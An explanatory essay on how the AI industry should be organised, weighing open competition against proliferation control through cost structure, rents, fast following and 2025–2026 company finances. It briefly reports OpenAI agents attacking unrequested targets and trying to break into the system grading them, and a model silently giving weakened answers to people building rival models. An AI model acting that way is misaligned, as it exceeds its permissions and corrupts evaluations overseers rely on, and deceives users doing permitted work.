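# Open competition or proliferation control: how the AI industry should be organised

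## The two positions and the terms they use

Advocates of open competition in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry fear that a few companies will own a technology every other business depends on, and will charge high prices for it. They want many developers, low entry costs and models that anyone may copy. Advocates of proliferation control fear a catastrophe, either because capable models reach people who would use them to do great harm or because companies racing one another build systems that nobody can control. They want a few supervised developers and want the most dangerous models kept out of general circulation, much as governments have tried since the 1940s to limit who has the material for nuclear bombs. Each side's remedy worsens the danger the other side fears, because having more developers widens access to dangerous models and intensifies the race, while having fewer reduces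 competition.

### A model held back

On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. It promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

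People who fear catastrophe see this as containment. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon "proliferate, potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". In a later update, it added that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had the safeguards needed for a general release. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the trusted partners, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

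An economist can describe the same events as a monopolist restricting supply. One seller had a product with no close substitute and sold it only to customers it chose, including several of the world's richest companies. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, likened the announcement to telling people that a bomb is about to fall on them and then saying, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who once led a research group at Google, quotes the remark in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026).

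Both descriptions can be true at once. The economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that a profit-seeking monopolist sells less than would be best for society, and at a higher price, but that the smaller quantity may do some good where the product harms third parties. So the merits of holding Mythos Preview back depend on how much damage a wide release would have done and how much everyone else lost by not having it. Much of the public argument has been about Anthropic's motives, but knowing them would not settle either question.

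### Terms

Mythos Preview is a foundation model, a large AI model trained at high cost on broad data and adaptable to many uses. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a developer cannot easily sell the useful abilities without the dangerous one. A frontier developer is a company building models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model is no less dangerous once the frontier has moved past it. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, therefore uses a separate term, "powerful AI", for a level of capability that matters to national security regardless of where the frontier is.

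Training sets the values of a model's parameters, or weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can run and modify it. Someone with enough technical skill can then remove the safeguards, as CNAS points out, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests.

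In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep a producer supplying, and a producer usually earns it because something keeps rivals out. Suppose a company would keep supplying a model at $10 per unit, a price that covers running costs and a fair return on the cost of training. If it can charge $25 because it has no rival, $15 of that is rent. A high price alone is therefore weak evidence of rent, because some of it may be needed to cover training. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. A concentrated market can still be contestable, meaning that the threat of new entrants restrains the incumbents, however few they are. Vipra and Korinek advise regulators to protect that threat rather than try to change the number of firms. They expect the market for the best models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm could serve the market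 more cheaply than two or more could.

The security side adds two terms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the harms that worry advocates of control, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals, would be terrible but fall far short of that. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, and proliferation control limits who can obtain it by controlling inputs, knowledge, products or licences. The word comes from nuclear policy, but the physical facts differ. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas models spread easily once their weights are out.

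### Each position as a chain of premises

The argument for open competition runs roughly as follows.

1. Foundation models will become an input to most kinds of work, so their sellers may end up competing for a share of the whole economy.
2. High training costs and scarce inputs favour a few large sellers of the best models.
3. Sellers who face no credible entrant charge more, supply less, and can cut off customers whose business they would like for themselves.
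4. Large and protected incomes pay for lobbying, and the rules that result keep entrants out. The name for this is regulatory capture: the shaping of rules by the regulated firms for their own benefit.
5. Governments should therefore keep entry open, protect open-weight models, and be suspicious of any safety rule that only a giant can afford to obey.

Much of the case for open competition comes from economists. Forecasts of productivity gains from AI assume broad access to affordable tools, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), and that access depends largely on markets staying open to entrants. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, warn that market concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. The legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, worked out in 2017 how rules that separate lines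 of banking business might apply to digital markets. Korinek and Vipra take up her idea for AI companies as a last resort.

Companies that buy models have their own reasons to agree. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote that he feared a few models would "eat everything they see". The business newsletter Stratechery quotes him in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* and adds that Microsoft could be one of the companies that lose out. *AI Safety or Market Control?*, in Open Magazine, reports that the investor Joe Lonsdale holds a stake in Anthropic but expects the safety rules the company favours to produce an oligopoly. The best-known proponent of this view in government is David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, who calls Anthropic's proposals regulatory capture.

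The argument for control has a different starting point.

1. The most capable models can already help with serious cyberattacks, and their successors may help with biological weapons or escape their developers' control.
2. Safeguards are imperfect, and on an open-weight model they are optional.
3. Nobody can take back a published model.
4. Rivalry creates a race dynamic, that is, pressure on each developer to move faster or take less care because a rival may arrive first.
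5. A small number of developers is easier to monitor, and easier to bring to an agreement.
6. Frontier development should therefore stay with a few supervised firms, which release their most dangerous models only to vetted users or not at all.

Safety researchers have made the case about monitoring since at least 2023, when Vipra and Korinek recorded it. Its most prominent advocates today run the companies concerned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They spoke again on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists Amodei's outline of a law, a memo by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asking for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence,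 and support from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposed global pact to keep humans in control.

Hardly any of these people defends the whole chain of reasoning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. None of them caps the number of developers. Someone who thinks AI development is dangerous still needs a separate argument that only a few firms should do it, and someone who thinks it is dangerous to have only a few firms still needs a separate argument that anyone should be able to copy the models. The need for these arguments is easy to miss because people tend to confuse three separate questions.

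### How many developers, who has access, who supervises

The debate involves three largely independent questions: how many firms develop frontier models, who may use or copy those models, and who supervises the developers.

Access to AI models can be open even when few companies develop them. In July 2023 Meta gave away Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, for research and commercial use. A great many companies could use these models, though few could have paid to train them. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 is now used in a similar way. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports Sacks as saying that two American startups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, built on it by training it further on their own data. Vipra and Korinek describe another arrangement, in which one or a few producers keep their weights private but,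 like electricity companies, are required by a regulator to offer customers equal access at reasonable prices.

Strict licensing can also coexist with many developers. A large country, for example, may have thousands of banks, each of which must hold a licence and admit examiners. Amodei borrows from banking the idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's objection that such duties are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and are poorly suited to the many small custom models that businesses use. If he is right, strict supervision reduces the number of developers, whether or not anyone intends it to. The size of the reduction would depend on where the law sets its threshold, and a rule for frontier models alone would spare most small developers.

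Supervision also changed hands in the Mythos case, while the number of developers stayed the same. In April Anthropic alone decided who could use the model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Days later the US government required an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or the restricted Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers until the start of July. An advocate of control could welcome either decision-maker, or neither. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race invites the worst outcomes, but asks why the company winning the race should set its pace. So far the industry has largely supervised itself. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and VandeHei and Allen note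 that no new law had followed by early December.

### Misuse and loss of control

Advocates of control also worry about two kinds of catastrophe. In misuse, a person uses an obedient model to do harm. In loss of control, the model pursues something its developers did not intend, and they cannot correct it. Amodei traces the two to different causes. Misuse depends on the safeguards around a model and how well the developer has tested them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well anyone can see its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

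An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why the distinction matters for industry structure. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), though this is the forecast of one well-informed person with a stake in the outcome. The agents were under evaluation at the time, so vetting customers or keeping the weights secret would not have prevented the incident.

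Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. The risk of misuse depends on how many people can get at a dangerous capability, so vetted access, secure weights, filters on dangerous answers and quick repair of vulnerable software all help. Project Glasswing was a programme of this kind. For loss of control, which depends on the care and speed of the few companies at the frontier, the characteristic remedy is coordinated pacing, in which several developers limit the speed of capability research under an agreement or common rule. A company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a long time when American frontier companies are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pacing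 does little about a dangerous model that is already free to download.

Fable 5 came with restrictions of both kinds. Requests about hacking or biology went to a weaker model, and the user saw a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that requests for help in building frontier language models got a deliberately weakened answer and no notice. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. After protests, it made these interventions visible too. Ng thought the limits on hacking and biological weapons were well justified, but objected to the limits on building competing models as a use of "safety" to hinder competitors. A rule against misuse can leave rivals largely unaffected, but a company that tries on its own to slow the race has to slow its rivals, and outsiders can't easily distinguish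 that from an ordinary attempt to hinder them.

### The industry in late 2026

The leading developers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Elon Musk's SpaceX also among the largest. They sell access to closed models, and at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. Both groups rely on suppliers of computing power. Nvidia designs the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. According to Stratechery, these firms gained most from the first years of the boom, while Anthropic and OpenAI together lost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out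 the data centres. The roles overlap considerably. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is a major supplier of its computing power, and Google has invested in Anthropic while competing with it. CNAS finds meaningful concentration among the suppliers of chips and data centres as well as among model developers.

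## How AI development could concentrate and who would collect the rents

An industry can be concentrated without anyone in it earning rents. Whether model developers will earn them depends largely on how much it costs to build and run a leading model, and how much it costs others to catch up.

### Why one producer can be cheaper than two

Economists call costs subadditive when one firm can produce a given quantity more cheaply than two firms could by dividing it between them. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

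C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply any relevant quantity more cheaply than two or more firms could. Foundation models seem to fit, since a developer pays for training once and then pays very little for each answer. Suppose training costs $1 billion and answering each query costs one cent. One firm answering 100 billion queries spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on answers, or two cents per query. Two firms answering 50 billion each spend $3 billion in total, or three cents per query, because both pay for training.

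The inequality holds however large the market becomes, because the second firm always needs its own model, but the duplicated spending shrinks as a share of the total. If people send 10 trillion queries, one firm spends $101 billion and two firms spend $102 billion, only about 1% more. A market can therefore satisfy the textbook definition and still have room for several firms. How many depends on the cost of training relative to demand, and both have been growing. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled every year over the 15 years to 2024. They point out that as training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, and only growth in demand offsets this.

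Competition on price makes matters worse for the second firm. If both firms sell identical models, each gains by undercutting the other until the price falls to one cent, and neither recovers its billion. This is called Bertrand competition, and it cannot last. Either one firm leaves, or the two make their products different enough that customers will pay extra for the one they prefer. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition in November 2024, when many observers believed that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs.

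AI development also has economies of scope, meaning that one firm can supply several products more cheaply than several specialists could. The same model can plan a holiday and look for errors in code. Adapting it to a new field costs far less than training it, and the customer often supplies the necessary data. A newcomer that trained a model for medicine alone would have to recover the full training cost from medicine, while a general developer can spread that cost over every field it sells to.

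The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue from this cost structure that governments should act before one or two companies entrench themselves. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out the argument in order to reject it. According to the argument, the leading companies raise enough capital for training runs that nobody else dares to match. They offer the resulting models cheaply or free, attract huge numbers of users, and train better models on the data those users generate, until a small early lead becomes impossible to overcome. Narechania himself acknowledged that the fixed costs of software are modest beside those of a power station and its grid, and that several firms can survive in one market if their products differ.

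### Barriers beyond the training bill

User data is the weakest part of that argument. Social networks become more useful to each member as others join, but a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly from the presence of other users. They gain indirectly if the developer learns from other users' conversations. Vipra and Korinek considered this gain minor in 2023 compared with the savings from scale, and wrote in their later version that such data was not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can even favour a laggard if the leader learns sufficiently less from each additional batch than from the one before.

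Chips are a more serious obstacle. One bank estimated in early 2024 that Nvidia supplied 98% of the graphics processors in data centres. Developers at the frontier need very large numbers of the newest chips at once, while those willing to stay behind it can train more slowly on older, more plentiful hardware. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few firms to dominate the best models and competition in lesser models to stay intense.

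Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and they tend to join companies that already have the chips, where they can get enough compute for ambitious experiments and learn from colleagues who have built leading models. A new company must therefore pay a premium to hire them. Training more researchers takes years, and universities have been losing the people who would teach them. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that industry hired 73% of new AI PhDs in 2022, up from 21% in 2004.

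A company that arrives first can secure these inputs before anyone else wants them, and its customers may stay out of habit. How long this advantage lasts is less certain. When the two economists first wrote, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The economists now described the market as fiercely competitive rather than led by one company, but they still warned that it could become concentrated.

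Part of the reason is a mechanism that earlier digital markets lacked. AI already helps to write the software used in AI research, so the laboratory with the best internal model may improve its next model fastest. Unless progress becomes harder at a similar rate, the leader pulls further ahead with each generation. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could lead to a large monopoly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share prospectus that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. The prospectus is evidence of what Anthropic is attempting, but only weak evidence that the loop will favour one firm, because a company trying to attract investors has reasons to describe a winner-takes-all prize.

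### Five ways to take rents

If one developer, or two or three acting alike, became hard to challenge, the most obvious way to profit would be to raise prices. A developer might first use predatory pricing, selling below cost to drive out rivals or deter new ones, and raise prices afterwards. Businesses that had built their products around its model would find it hard to leave. Vipra and Korinek suspected something like this in 2023, when several companies offered free chatbots, but acknowledged that an intention to eliminate competitors is difficult to prove.

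A developer can also favour its own products in markets that depend on its model. A developer that sells a legal research tool and also supplies the model behind a rival's tool can charge the rival more, or keep the newest model for itself for six months. OpenAI gave selected companies early access to GPT-4, including Duolingo, Morgan Stanley and Stripe, in which Sam Altman had been an early investor. Bundling can have a similar effect. When Microsoft and Google added AI to their office software in 2023, both planned to charge businesses $30 per user per month. A company selling only a writing assistant then had to persuade customers to pay for something their office software already included.

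Such integration can also lower prices. If the model developer and the maker of the legal tool are separate companies with market power, each adds a markup and the customer pays both, whereas a merged company adds only one. So selling its own applications does not by itself show that a developer is causing harm. Stronger evidence would be that it offers rivals worse terms than it gives its own products, especially if differences in cost do not explain those terms.

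Refusing access altogether is the harshest form of this behaviour. A supplier can destroy a business built on its model by withdrawing the model, and it has a motive to do so once it wants that business for itself. Altman promised in 2023 that OpenAI would not compete with its customers, which suggests that they were worried it would. Anthropic's short-lived decision in June 2026 to weaken Fable 5's answers to people building frontier models was a partial refusal aimed at possible competitors, although the company cited safety.

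An exclusive deal with a cloud provider can shift rents from the developer to the provider. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider through its investment in the company, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was also developing its own models, could use this position to strangle OpenAI. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked its investors, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. If the main suppliers of chips and capital each commit to one developer, a newcomer may be unable to obtain either.

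Finally, a large buyer can force down what it pays suppliers and staff. If three companies employed nearly everyone who knew how to train a frontier model, they could hold salaries below the competitive level. At present, specialists and suppliers seem to have more bargaining power. Specialists command enormous pay, and in March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection AI $650 million for a licence while hiring the start-up's co-founders and most of its staff. Chip makers and cloud companies have also been able to charge high prices to developers in a hurry.

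### Money transferred and output lost

These practices do two kinds of damage that people often confuse. Suppose a model costs $10 per unit to run, and customers would buy 100 million units at that price. The developer's most profitable price is $25, at which customers buy 50 million units. The developer then collects $15 per unit above its running cost, or $750 million in total, which is a transfer from customers to the developer. Whether that transfer is objectionable depends on who ought to have the money.

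Nobody supplies the other 50 million units, which is a loss to society because buyers valued each one at more than the $10 it costs to run. If demand falls evenly as the price rises, those buyers lose an average of $7.50 per unit, or $375 million in total, and nobody else gains what they lose.

Rent and lost output can vary independently. If training the model cost $750 million, the developer breaks even and earns no rent, yet society still goes without the 50 million units. A developer able to charge each customer exactly what the service was worth to them would sell every useful unit and keep the entire gain. The size of a developer's profits is therefore poor evidence of whether output is being lost. A developer that refuses access to a business customer may gain little rent and still destroy a good product.

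The arithmetic also assumes that the developer tries to maximise profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That gives its directors legal room to charge less than they could, but does not oblige them to charge any particular price, so a customer with only one supplier would be relying on their goodwill.

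### Why followers might keep prices down

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a legal scholar, are affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns about catastrophic risk, but they think the AI industry is competitive and will probably remain so. Their main argument rests on fast following, or matching a leader's product soon afterwards at a fraction of the cost. They write that building the world's best model is extremely expensive, but building one that would have been the best six months ago is cheap. A leader can charge a monopoly price only for tasks that its model can do and no open-weight model can, and that set shrinks until the leader releases something new. Fast following also shortens the time for which anyone can confine a dangerous capability to one company.

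They give two reasons to expect fast following to continue. One is a scaling law, under which a model's error falls as a small power of the compute used in training. If the exponent is 0.05, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets an error only about 12% higher (10^0.05 is about 1.12), while halving the error would take about a million times more compute. A follower can therefore spend far less than the leader and still have a model that is only slightly worse.

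But small disadvantages can matter to customers. A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 13% of the time. The more people use AI for long tasks, the more they may be willing to pay for the last percentage point of accuracy. The leader's pricing power depends on this willingness to pay, which the scaling law doesn't measure because it describes only error.

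The other reason is that better methods keep reducing the cost of training. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. In their analogy, if the cost of laying railway track had fallen as fast in the nineteenth century, a rival could have built a parallel line a few years later for very little, and the first railway's monopoly would have been brief.

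The estimate supports their conclusion far better over two years than over six months. If a leading model costs $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it halves every eight months, a follower would pay about $590 million after six months, $350 million after a year and $125 million after two years. Cheaper chips would reduce these figures further, but matching the model after six months would still be expensive.

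Goldstein and Salib's best-known example also covers a longer period than they suggest. OpenAI has reported spending more than $100 million on training GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the much better V3 for just over $5 million. They describe the interval as a year, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and V3 at the end of 2024, about 21 months later. A comparison with OpenAI's best model at the time, which was only slightly better than V3, would show how cheaply a company can follow close behind the leader, but they give no training cost for that model. The $5 million also excludes the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. They reply that the research is now done and that anyone could repeat the result for about the same sum. That is true of V3, but a company that wants to follow the next frontier model will have to do new research.

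Followers also need a reason to give their work away. Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its sales. A company whose only product is a model has no other business to cover its costs. If the few firms that finance open-weight models stopped releasing them, the pressure on the leaders' prices would weaken, even if following the leaders remained technically easy.

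Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case on user data. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at difficult problems whose solutions a computer can check, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. Progress depends on good problems and simulated environments, neither of which requires a billion users. Training too much on users' approval can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. User data might matter again if models had to learn physical trades by watching people work, but Goldstein and Salib see little evidence for this so far.

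Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that simulated environments and synthetic data save on data by using more compute. A newcomer who no longer needs a large user base may therefore need more chips, which it must buy in a market much more concentrated than the one it wants to enter. Goldstein and Salib confine their analysis to the market for models, but they agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated and that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains.

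Goldstein and Salib's remaining argument is that some temporary market power can fund invention, as patents do. A company has little reason to spend billions on training if it expects rivals to copy its work immediately and compete the price down to running costs. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on growth through innovation, to argue that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep trying but not so much that success earns them nothing. On this view, about four firms at the frontier with quick followers behind them might be close to ideal, and the rents from a brief lead give firms a reason to build the next model.

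This is hard to reconcile with a future that Goldstein and Salib sketch elsewhere in the essay. Four companies each take $10 trillion in revenue in 2045, in a world economy of $672 trillion, and competition holds their profits to 1%, like those of American grocery stores. Customers pay little more than the cost of energy and computing, which leaves very little for training the next generation of models. They offer this only as one possible outcome, but it has the same problem as the two identical firms that never recover their billion. The market can support frontier research only if prices stay some way above running costs, which means customers pay for more than the answers they receive.

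### One billion, five billion, thirteen billion

Goldstein and Salib test the natural-monopoly argument with figures for OpenAI. They speculatively put the cost of training GPT-5 at around $1 billion. They estimate that running the models for customers costs perhaps $5 billion, and they expect revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Subtracting both costs from revenue leaves about $7 billion. They conclude that a market in which an initial investment of $1 billion produces so much revenue does not have fixed costs high enough to keep competitors out.

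The figures are not comparable, because the $5 billion is based on a July 2024 article about OpenAI's expected costs for that year, while the revenue is for 2025, when the company had many more users. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have since leaked. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports figures from them that the Financial Times verified.

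| OpenAI, $ billion | Goldstein and Salib's comparison | Accounts for 2025, from Zitron |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13 | 13.07 |
| Running the models / cost of revenue | 5 | 7.5 |
| Training one model / all research and development | 1 | 19.18 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | – | 7.3 |
| Left over | 7 | −20.92 |

OpenAI's running costs were 50% higher than the essay assumes. Even so, revenue exceeded them by $5.57 billion, enough to pay for five $1 billion training runs. To that extent Goldstein and Salib are right. But OpenAI spent more than three times that surplus on research and development. A single successful training run is a small part of what a company spends to stay at the frontier, because it must also pay for failed runs, experiments, staff and work on unreleased models. About $10.6 billion of the research budget went to Microsoft, which Zitron takes to be mostly the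 cost of training.

Goldstein and Salib anticipate the objection, writing that frontier companies lose money probably because they are investing heavily in growth and not because past investments have failed. Much of the research in 2025 was for later models, so it would be unfair to charge all of it to that year's customers. A rough correction is to compare the 2025 surplus with the research budget for 2024, when OpenAI was developing many of the products it sold in 2025. That budget was $7.81 billion, well above the surplus of $5.57 billion. This does not prove that OpenAI's models fail to pay for themselves, because a successful model may earn money for more than a year. But it suggests that the relevant fixed cost is several times the $1 billion in the essay, and that staying at the frontier was still not paying for itself in 2025, even for the company with the best-known product.

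### Prices, leadership and profits

Prices have fallen quickly. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of GPT-4 output by 92% in less than 20 months, according to Korinek and Vipra. It released o3 in April 2025 at $10 per million input tokens, cut the price to $2 in June, and released o3's successor, GPT-5, at $1.25 in August. Goldstein and Salib give the same prices for o3 and GPT-5 but say o3 was OpenAI's best public model in January, when the company had released only a smaller version, o3-mini. The eightfold fall therefore took under four months, and most of it was a discount on an existing model. Perhaps OpenAI had found a cheaper way to run o3, or perhaps the original price included a wide margin that it could not sustain. Either way, it acted like a company that faced competition.

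Prices for the most capable models have not followed the same path. In April 2026, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens, twenty times GPT-5's launch price. Anthropic sold the model only to selected organisations, so this was hardly an ordinary market price, but it fits the idea that a leading developer can charge a large premium for an ability nobody else yet offers.

Open-weight models limit that premium less than their measured quality might suggest. On the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used in November 2024, OpenAI's best model scored 1340 and Meta's freely available Llama 3.1 scored 1267. Under the ranking's formula, that 73-point gap means that people shown answers from both would have preferred the closed model about 60% of the time. Yet OpenAI had a large lead in users and revenue. Paying customers may have cared about difficult tasks that such comparisons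 of short answers seldom capture. They may also have stayed with the name they knew, in which case a free model of nearly equal quality would do little to restrain prices.

The lead in generative AI has proved easy to lose. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's technology, together accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, against $6.7 billion for OpenAI according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Anthropic's revenue had been only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind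 Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI still has far more users, with more than 900 million people using ChatGPT every week in early 2026, so which company leads depends on whether one measures revenue or usage.

An advocate of open competition could reply that the lead has passed from one very well-financed company to another. Anthropic began in 2021, and both Google and Amazon invested in it. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, which implies that it reached the frontier after using up only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Many large companies could afford that, but doing the same now would cost more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's analysis for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million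 in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's rise shows that a new company could reach the frontier at 2023 prices, but it is weaker evidence that a company starting today could do so.

Anthropic's results are mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity it reserves years ahead. The loss also includes $2 billion in accounting charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made a margin of 15%, down from 19%. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan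 sees this as a possible sign of pressure from cheaper competitors, but the sum is only about 3.5% of quarterly revenue, and large customers receive discounts in many industries.

For now, suppliers of compute are collecting much of what customers pay. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was well over half of its third-quarter revenue. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Some of this money covers the cost of buildings, electricity and chips, so not all of it is rent. But Anthropic says that it pays a high premium for short-term capacity, and part of a premium caused by scarcity is likely to be rent. Some suppliers also earn income from their rivals' success. *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) lists planned commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud business and $110 billion to Amazon's. If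 Anthropic takes customers from Google's models, Google recovers part of the loss through Anthropic's payments for cloud services.

### Temporary losses or lasting competition

Falling prices and heavy losses are what one would expect both in a market that stays competitive and in the years before a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra recall that many digital platforms went through a long period of entry, fierce competition and large losses. The hope of monopoly rents had drawn many companies in, but most eventually gave up, and the survivors began to earn those rents. The state of the AI industry in 2026 does not show which of the two outcomes it is heading for, but some developments would.

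The most direct evidence would be the price of an unchanged model after a serious rival withdrew or fell behind. If the seller raised the price and kept its customers, the earlier low prices would start to look like an investment in gaining a monopoly. If new sellers entered within months in response to the increase, the market would be contestable even with very few firms. Neither has happened yet at the frontier, where several companies are still closely matched.

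Accounts for each generation of models would help too. A company that sells answers for less than they cost to produce can profit only if it raises prices later, while one that spends the surplus from its existing models on the next one may be in a healthy competitive business. OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of revenue in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. This is evidence against simple predatory pricing, at least on average across their products, but the leaders could still gain a monopoly by spending so much on research that nobody else can keep up.

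That possibility depends on whether the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market. So far the market has grown faster. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its compute spending, by You's estimate, grows about fourfold a year. But revenue growth has slowed. At the latest quarterly rate of 47%, revenue would grow roughly 4.7-fold in a year, not much faster than compute spending. If revenue growth fell below cost growth and stayed there, fewer companies would probably be able to pay for a frontier model, even if nobody intended that.

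The effect of long contracts on competition depends on how much new capacity suppliers can build. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. Tully finds that 70% of the value of seven of its largest contracts, worth $630 billion together, is non-cancellable. If demand disappoints, a company with such obligations will want to keep its data centres busy at almost any price above the cost of electricity, and customers will benefit. If demand is strong and chips remain scarce, the contracts will have reserved capacity that a newcomer would need.

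The gap between leaders and followers will matter most, and months are an imperfect measure of it. Six months was a small gap when a new model wrote slightly better prose, but it is a large one if the newest model can finish a week's work that the previous one could not, because customers will then pay far more for the leader's model. If the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe takes hold, the gap should widen with each generation, both in time and in what customers will pay to avoid waiting. If followers can use nearly the same tools to speed up their own research, the gap should hold steady or close, and rents at the frontier should remain large but brief.

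## How competition between laboratories could raise the risk of catastrophe

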